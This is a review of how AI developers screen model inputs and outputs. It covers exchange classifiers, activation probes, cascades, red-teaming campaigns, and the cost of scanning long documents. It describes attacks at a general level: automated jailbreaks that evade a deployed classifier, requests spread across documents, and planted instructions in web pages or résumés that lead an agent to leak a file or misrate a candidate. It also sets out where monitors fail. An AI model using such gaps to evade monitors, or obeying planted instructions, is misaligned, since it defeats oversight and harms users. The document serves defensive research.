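Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much better a classifier performs when it sees the reply as well as the prompt. They collected 41,944 replies from seven models, 3.7% of them harmful, and trained five classifiers on the prompts and replies together. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.04 for random scores on this data. The classifiers scored 0.05 to 0.51 with only the prompt and 0.65 to 0.89 with the reply as well. The gap might be smaller for a classifier trained only on prompts.

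One reason for the gap is that models respond differently to the same prompt. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, only 18 drew one from all of them. A guard that reads only the input would have to predict whether the model it protects will put the parts together and comply.

The classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their final scores after the first 30% of the reply. By then, however, a user watching the reply appear could already have read something harmful. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the beginning until the first check, which adds a short delay. Their prompts were single requests, so the results show that seeing the reply helps in general, but not how well it reveals a request spread over a long document.

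### How strong the red-teaming evidence is

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack both of its systems. They looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on at least six of the questions, the answer scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

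| | Earlier pair | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for the prompt | Based on Claude Haiku 3.5 | Based on Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Classifier for the reply | Smaller model that could not see the prompt | The same classifier, with the prompt in view |
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
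| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The rate fell by slightly more than half, but the counts are small, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one runs from about 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange classifier could have done anything from cutting the rate by 95% to roughly doubling it. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time.

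Even that interval requires assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently, at a steady rate per query. But one skilled person may find several related attacks, and people differ in how many queries they use to develop one. The 100-hour figure describes a single attack, so it is little help in estimating how long the next would take to find.

Two later versions, which added a first check that uses less compute, had six high-risk vulnerabilities in 767,000 queries. In total, the three systems that judge the prompt and reply together had eight in 993,000 queries, or 0.43 times the earlier pair's rate (interval about 0.15 to 1.1). This makes it more likely that the improvement is real. But Anthropic had also updated the classifiers, replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards, so the campaigns are not directly comparable.

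In the original comparison, the exchange classifier used a larger model to judge replies than the earlier pair did, which made the system about 50% more expensive to run. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the larger model rather than from seeing the prompt. A fairer test would give the larger model only the replies.

The protected models also differed, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Stricter blocking probably doesn't explain the result either, since they set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the exchange classifier refused less of the real traffic.

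The counts also include every kind of successful attack, so it is unclear from them how many of the 13 vulnerabilities relied on a distributed request, or whether the exchange classifier stopped that kind more often than others. The case for exchange classifiers as a defense against combined meaning therefore rests more on how they work than on these numbers.

A low discovery rate does not guarantee protection against a determined attacker. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attack on Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier with 25 harmful biology prompts. The attack got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the protected model. It does not depend on spreading a request through a document, so it exposes a different weakness.

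Newer systems may be stronger. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports August tests that found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The tests covered each product as a whole, so they cannot show how much of the difference was due to classifiers.

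### Do these attacks weaken the answers?

Distributed requests can make the protected model worse at its task, which is one reason to worry less about them. A model that has to reconstruct a request and disguise its answer may make more mistakes. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss and measured drops in accuracy of up to 92%.

Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that combined a distributed request with a disguised answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

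A loss of this size could be a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs many correct steps in a row. But the attacker can choose the attack that causes the smaller loss, and the difference between the two attacks suggests that others might cause even less. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

The loss also seems to shrink as models improve. Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, applied 28 attacks to several Claude models and gave them five tests of harmless questions in biology and other sciences. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score and Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6's average score fell from 92.4% to 87.3%. The automated attack that got past the exchange classifier reduced the protected models' performance by less than 5%.

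Most of the 28 attacks encoded the text instead of distributing it, so an attack that spreads a request over a long document might reduce the model's performance more. Attacks that added more tokens tended to cause larger losses in performance, with a rank correlation of 0.69. In a preliminary test on longer biology tasks, in which an agent used tools and delegated work, nine attacks reduced the score by 40% on average. The researchers had adapted the attacks to agents in only one way, and a skilled attacker might find another that reduces the score less.

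Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe. An operator can treat this loss as a possible extra obstacle, but it depends on the model, the attack and the task. It offers no protection when the harmful task is easy, such as sending a file to the wrong person.

### Harm that doesn't appear in the reply

An exchange classifier can catch harmful meaning that comes from combining parts of a document only if the reply reveals it. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction to forward a private file. The agent's output may be just a short command with a file name and an address. The command contains no dangerous information, and it would be correct if the user had asked for it.

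Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers meant to detect help with weapons, which this command does not provide. Nor does an assistant that rates a candidate "qualified" because of hidden text in a résumé. Both outputs are ordinary, but they are harmful because of whose instruction the model followed.

To catch such cases, a guard has to compare each action with the user's intent before the action takes effect. Stopping a reply halfway can limit how much harmful text a user sees, but it can't undo an action already taken, such as sending an email.

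Anthropic's auto mode lets Claude take many actions without asking for approval. One check scans files, web pages and other tool results before Claude reads them, and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to hijack Claude. A separate classifier evaluates each action before it runs. Google's Chrome browser has a similar safeguard, a separate model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal.

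Checking an agent's actions one at a time can miss harm that is spread across them, just as checking a document in pieces can. Opening a confidential file and posting an update on a public page might each be justified, yet an agent could leak data by doing one after the other. The guard needs a record of earlier actions to detect this, and on a long task that record can become another long document to check.

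## Developers' reports on scanning long inputs at scale, and the cost

Most of the guards described so far are separate models, so the system reads each text twice, once to check it and once to answer. The check adds little to the cost of a one-line question, but when a user uploads a 100,000-token report and wants a one-paragraph summary, nearly all of the work is reading, which the check repeats. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the total cost. In January 2026, Anthropic and the researchers' employer, Google DeepMind, both published accounts of how they avoid most of that expense.

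### How a probe avoids a second reading

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates at every layer. An activation probe calculates a harm score from these lists, which are the model's internal states. The protected model already computes these states to produce its answer, so the only extra computation is the probe's own.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how little computation a probe adds. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, a simple probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. For the 100,000-token report, the probe needs 38 billion operations and the guard needs 800 trillion, about 21,000 times as many. The estimate leaves out the part of the guard's computation that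 grows with the amount of earlier text, so it understates the gap for long documents.

Other sources give different ratios, from over 10,000 in Kramár and colleagues to about a million in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026). The ratio depends heavily on the size of the model the probe replaces.

Only someone who runs the protected model can use a probe, which rules out customers of a closed commercial service. A probe also works only with the model whose internal states it was trained on, so a developer has to train a new one for each model.

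Some small classifiers that use internal states still require a second reading of the input. *HazardAuditor* (2026) describes a guard with eight billion parameters that writes out its reasoning about an agent's actions. When the researchers attached a small classifier to the guard's internal states, the guard still had to process the input but no longer had to write anything. The average delay fell from 3.14 seconds to 0.30, and the share of safe cases it recognized fell from 88% to 41%. They consider the fast version suitable only for a first screening.

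### From token scores to a verdict

A probe scores every token, so it needs a rule for combining those scores into one for the document. In the table, v_j is the harm score of token j, n is the number of tokens, and a_j is token j's weight, which is e raised to the power of a learned relevance score.

| Rule | Score for the document |
|---|---|
| Mean | (v_1 + … + v_n) / n |
| Attention | (a_1·v_1 + … + a_n·v_n) / (a_1 + … + a_n) |
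| Maximum | the largest v_j |
| Rolling window | the attention formula applied to every run of 10 successive tokens, keeping the largest result |

Kramár and colleagues tested attention, maximum and rolling designs that use 10 or 20 heads. Each head has its own learned scores, and the designs combine the heads' results.

To illustrate the rules, suppose a million-token document contains a 50-token harmful request. Each token in the request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the operator flags any document that scores above 0. The request's tokens also have relevance scores 5 points higher than the rest.

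| Document | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request of 50 tokens | −0.999 | −0.92 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless, with one token at 8 by mistake | −1.00 | −1.00 | 8 | −0.1 |

As with segment scores, the mean hides a short request, and the maximum lets one stray token flag a harmless document. Attention raises the request's share of the total weight from 0.005% to just 0.7%. The rolling window handles both cases correctly because nine ordinary neighbors outweigh the stray token. It would fail if the stray token also had a high relevance score, since it would then dominate its window.

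### Google DeepMind's tests on million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 short prompts and set the thresholds on other short prompts. When choosing thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

For the long tests, they surrounded harmless coding questions with code from related public repositories. The prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, at least nine times the length of the 100,000-token report. They made long attacks in a similar way, putting a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

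| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window (selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Maximum, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
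| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Performance on short prompts was again a poor guide to performance on long ones. The attention probe performed similarly to the selected probe on short prompts but missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. The 20-head maximum flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82.1% of long ones, while the selected probe's rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. The 20-head maximum flags more long prompts because each head has more chances to produce a stray high score, and the any-segment rule has the same weakness.

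The percentages for most of the classifiers are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, so the selected probe's 3.0% would be seven misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 6%. This is precise enough to distinguish the selected probe from the mean and attention probes, but not from the automated design, which missed 11 attacks, or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed 14.

The results also depend on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, the selected probe missed 10.0% of long attacks and flagged 0.4% of harmless long prompts. The automated design's misses rose from 4.8% to 30.3%. For the 20-head maximum, false alarms fell from 82.1% to 23.4% while misses rose only to 0.9%, which suggests that a stricter threshold for long prompts might prevent many of its false alarms. Szczepaniak and colleagues recommended a similar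 adjustment for DeFuse. Kramár and colleagues do not report AUROC for long prompts, which would show how much adjusting the threshold could help.

The last three rows show general-purpose models instructed to classify the prompt. Flash Lite, the smallest, missed more than half of the long attacks. Flash and Pro missed slightly smaller shares of long attacks than of short ones, but the long set used different harmful requests, so this doesn't show that length helped them. Both still did much better than most of the guards that Chen and colleagues tested on far shorter inputs. To get this result, an operator would have to pay to run a large model over a million tokens.

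Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, so its design could handle the task, and it had lacked suitable examples. But this training cost 22 times as much. A million-token prompt produces a million lists of numbers, and the full set of long prompts doesn't fit in the processors' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out.

Only training requires these extra resources, and the finished probe takes no more compute to run than others of its kind. The extra resources may therefore be worthwhile for a developer who has settled on one design, but they would be harder to justify during a search for new ones. DeepMind's automated search, AlphaEvolve, evaluated about 2,500 designs, and the researchers trained most of the final designs 100 times from different starting points.

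Kramár and colleagues say in one place that their probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their main results support the claim about cost better than the claim about accuracy. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% across all the test sets, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. Only Flash Lite did worse, at 3.71%.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every input and sends only some inputs to one that needs more. DeepMind's version has two thresholds for the probe's score. It allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

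At its best setting, this cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The saving is less clear, because Kramár and colleagues say in one place that this setting sends 8% of prompts to Flash and in another that it sends about 3%. If all prompts cost the same, those shares would cut Flash's cost to about a twelfth or a thirty-third. The paper also reports a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, perhaps because it used a different setting or because prompts in the uncertain range were shorter. Most of the error bars overlap, so the ranking of the classifiers is also uncertain.

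In Anthropic's cascades, the first stage can only pass an exchange or escalate it, not refuse it, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. Anthropic's original cascade used a small language model for this stage, which needed about a third as much compute as the main classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the cascade's total compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the main classifier on everything would need, and that the small model accounted for 77% of that total.

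Anthropic then replaced the small model with a probe on the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and used almost no compute itself, so total compute fell from 0.43 to about 0.055. For escalated exchanges, the final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the main classifier's. In tests, such combinations did better than either part alone, partly because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's probe also averages its scores over neighboring tokens, for the same reason that DeepMind's uses a rolling window.

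The share of requests that a cascade escalates can be a misleading measure of cost when some requests are very long. Suppose 1% of requests contain 100,000 tokens and the rest contain 1,000. If the probe escalates half of the long requests and 5% of the others, it escalates about 5.5% of requests but 28% of all tokens. Cunningham and colleagues report an eightfold saving from switching to a probe. Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives that figure if every request costs the same, so either the escalated requests were about average length or the estimate ignored length.

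Such a cascade also cannot catch an attack that its first stage passes. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) gives an example from software that handles security alerts. The full set of checks caught 94.5% of 200 attacks with a median delay of 14 seconds. When a small language model decided which requests needed those checks, the median delay fell to 0.18 seconds and recall fell to 58%. Sending the requests that the small model judged harmless to the full checks restored recall to 95% but required more calls than having no first stage.

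Anthropic's first stage is evidently much better than that one, at least on the attacks Anthropic has tested. In long documents, though, dilution may weaken the first stage more than the second. An operator who used DeepMind's mean-scoring probe as the first stage would miss nearly all long attacks there, unless they set the escalation threshold so low that most harmless documents were escalated too.

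### Anthropic's savings and their baselines

Anthropic's percentages are measured against several baselines. The first classifiers it published added 23% to the computation needed to run the protected model. Cunningham and colleagues report that system's refusal rate on real traffic as 0.38%, while *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that reviews how developers screen traffic, describes the figure as a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals.

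The later comparisons start from Anthropic's rebuilt version of that system, the pair of classifiers that judged the prompt and the reply separately. The table gives each system's cost as a percentage of two baselines.

| System | Cost relative to the earlier pair | Cost relative to the exchange classifier | Real traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | 100% | 67% | 0.073% |
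| Exchange classifier | 150% | 100% | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8% | 18.5% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 2.3% | 0.050% |

The widely quoted reductions in compute, 5.4-fold for the first cascade and about 40-fold for the second, are relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Relative to the earlier pair, the reductions are 3.6-fold and about 29-fold.

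Escalating less traffic explains only part of the first reduction. Anthropic had also moved to a newer classifier and made its software more efficient. The new main classifier alone cut the cost to a third, so the cascade cut it by a further factor of about 1.8.

If the earlier pair also added 23% to the cost of the protected model, the last system adds 3.5% of that, or 0.8% of the model's cost, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of about 1%. On the same assumption, the exchange classifier would have added about 35%.

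The 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. It is far below 0.38%, but slightly above the rates for the two previous systems. Those two rates come from different traffic, in the first week after each system's launch, so the small rise may mean little.

A flag rate also differs from a false positive rate. *Exstill* describes the 0.05% as harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused, which would include any real attacks. The figure does not measure how many attacks the system missed, either.

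### What a 100,000-token document costs

Most operators don't run their own frontier model and have to buy a guard as a service. AWS charges $0.15 per 1,000 text units for the content filters in Bedrock Guardrails, according to its *Amazon Bedrock* price list. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, and AWS rounds up, so it bills a 5,600-character input as six units.

At four characters per token, the 100,000-token report has 400,000 characters, or 400 text units. The content filters cost 400 × $0.15 / 1,000 = $0.06. Blocking a list of forbidden topics costs another $0.06. An operator who receives 10,000 such reports a day would pay $600 a day for the content filters alone.

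The six-cent filtering charge would double the input cost with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On the same price list, Kimi K2.5 costs $0.60 per million input tokens in some US regions, so reading the report also costs $0.06. With Grok 4.3, at $1.25 per million, the filters would raise the input cost by about half.

Splitting text can raise the price because AWS rounds each input up to a whole number of units. A 512-token segment has about 2,048 characters, which AWS would bill as three units if the operator submitted it separately. The table also gives the shortest possible scanning time under AWS's highest and lowest regional quotas, ignoring its separate limit on calls.

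| How the operator submits the report | Calls | Text units | Price | Time at 200 units per second | At 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of 25,000 characters | 16 | 400 | $0.060 | 2 s | 16 s |
| 500-token segments, no overlap | 200 | 400 | $0.060 | 2 s | 16 s |
| 512-token segments, no overlap | 196 | 586 | $0.088 | 3 s | 23 s |
| 500-token segments, one every 250 tokens | 399 | 798 | $0.120 | 4 s | 32 s |
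| 512-token segments, one every 256 tokens | 390 | 1,169 | $0.175 | 6 s | 47 s |

Overlapping the segments doubles the price because it doubles the amount of text. Shortening the segments by 12 tokens saves about a third, with almost no effect on the text the guard receives. In practice, an operator would set segment lengths in characters, since the number of characters per token varies. The quota covers all of a customer's traffic, so one report would use up the allowance for at least 16 seconds in a region with the lowest limit.

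Microsoft bills the same way. According to its *Content Safety* price page, a text of 7,500 characters counts as eight records. The report's 40 or more calls to Prompt Shields would therefore use at least 400 records. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* gives an example price of $0.38 per 1,000 records, which would make 400 records cost about $0.15. LiteLLM's gateway stops sending pieces as soon as Microsoft's service flags one, but this saves little money because most documents are harmless and are scanned in full.

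Services that charge by the token can be much cheaper. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* page lists $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million each month, which comes to one cent for the report. AWS charges $0.07 per million input tokens for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B in some US regions, or 0.7 cents for the report plus a small charge for the guard's written output. This guard's recall held up best in the long-input tests by Chen and colleagues, so a higher price doesn't necessarily mean better detection on long documents.

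### Delay

Every extra call also takes time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured 50 to 90 milliseconds per check for guard models with seven to nine billion parameters on a consumer graphics card. A probe that reused the protected model's computation added about 4 milliseconds.

Checking 200 segments one after another, at 50 to 90 milliseconds each, would take 10 to 18 seconds, or twice as long with overlapping segments. Checking them in parallel shortens the wait but not the total work, so the operator needs more processors. These measurements are a rough guide at best, since the time per check depends on segment length and hardware.

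Checking a request with a second model also adds delay. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), one language model checked each query in a median of 667 milliseconds, and running a second after it raised the total to 1,831 milliseconds. A cascade adds this delay only to the requests it escalates. If 5.5% of requests took an extra 1.2 seconds, the average delay would rise by about 65 milliseconds, though requests with long documents might often be among those escalated.

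Artificial Analysis notes that an operator can often hide the delay of an input check by running it alongside the protected model. But the operator then can't block a harmful document before paying for the model to read it. A probe has the same drawback because it needs the internal states the model produces as it reads. The delay of an output check is harder to hide, since the application may have to hold back text until the check finishes. Artificial Analysis measured its published delays on 450 prompts in its three short-prompt datasets, sent one at a time, so they are a poor guide to delays with long documents or on busy systems.

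According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower Safety Reasoner should assess, and sometimes runs the slower model without making the user wait. In those cases, the verdict may arrive too late to stop a harmful answer or action.

### Reports from later in 2026

Developers kept using these methods as their models became more capable. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor three categories of cyber activity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse, and only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Fable 5 scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where its classifiers trigger. A false alarm may therefore give the user a worse answer rather than no answer, and the flag rate doesn't measure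 how much worse.

OpenAI went further with its Astra models by monitoring all use that involves tools for signs of misaligned behavior. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI acknowledges a "significant compute cost" but gives no percentage to compare with Anthropic's 1%.

### What the developers' tests leave out

DeepMind's long attacks each contained one complete harmful request in a large amount of code. None spread a request across a document, and the published figures combine the three positions where a request could appear. Anthropic's results are closer to the problem of distributed requests, but its comparison of probes with other classifiers cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, a fifth of the length of the report. Neither company broke down its results on real traffic by length, so a system that flagged one in five long documents could still have a very low overall flag rate if such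 documents were rare.

Adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the defense, are another gap. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories, in a single attempt without feedback. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten requests and Flash missed 20.7%. All the prompts were short, so no test combined a long document with a disguised request. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic paid people to attack its systems repeatedly, but it has not said how many used long inputs.

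The probes also target only requests about cyberattacks or weapons, so they don't cover most instructions that someone might plant in a résumé or an email. *Prompted to Discriminate* tested probes on several kinds of malicious input that were not in their training data, but all of the prompts were chat-style. According to the paper, probes will probably be most useful on the outputs of agents' tools, but they have not been tested there.

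Neither company reports recall on real traffic, which may be impossible to measure well because a developer would have to know about the attacks that every classifier missed. DeepMind also has not published the share of Gemini traffic that its deployed probes flag, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's 0.05%.

Some traffic never reaches a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software bugs could be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic also leaves some safeguards off deliberately. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company's generally released models have classifiers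 that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, while outside cyber evaluators and some early partners use models with fewer safeguards.
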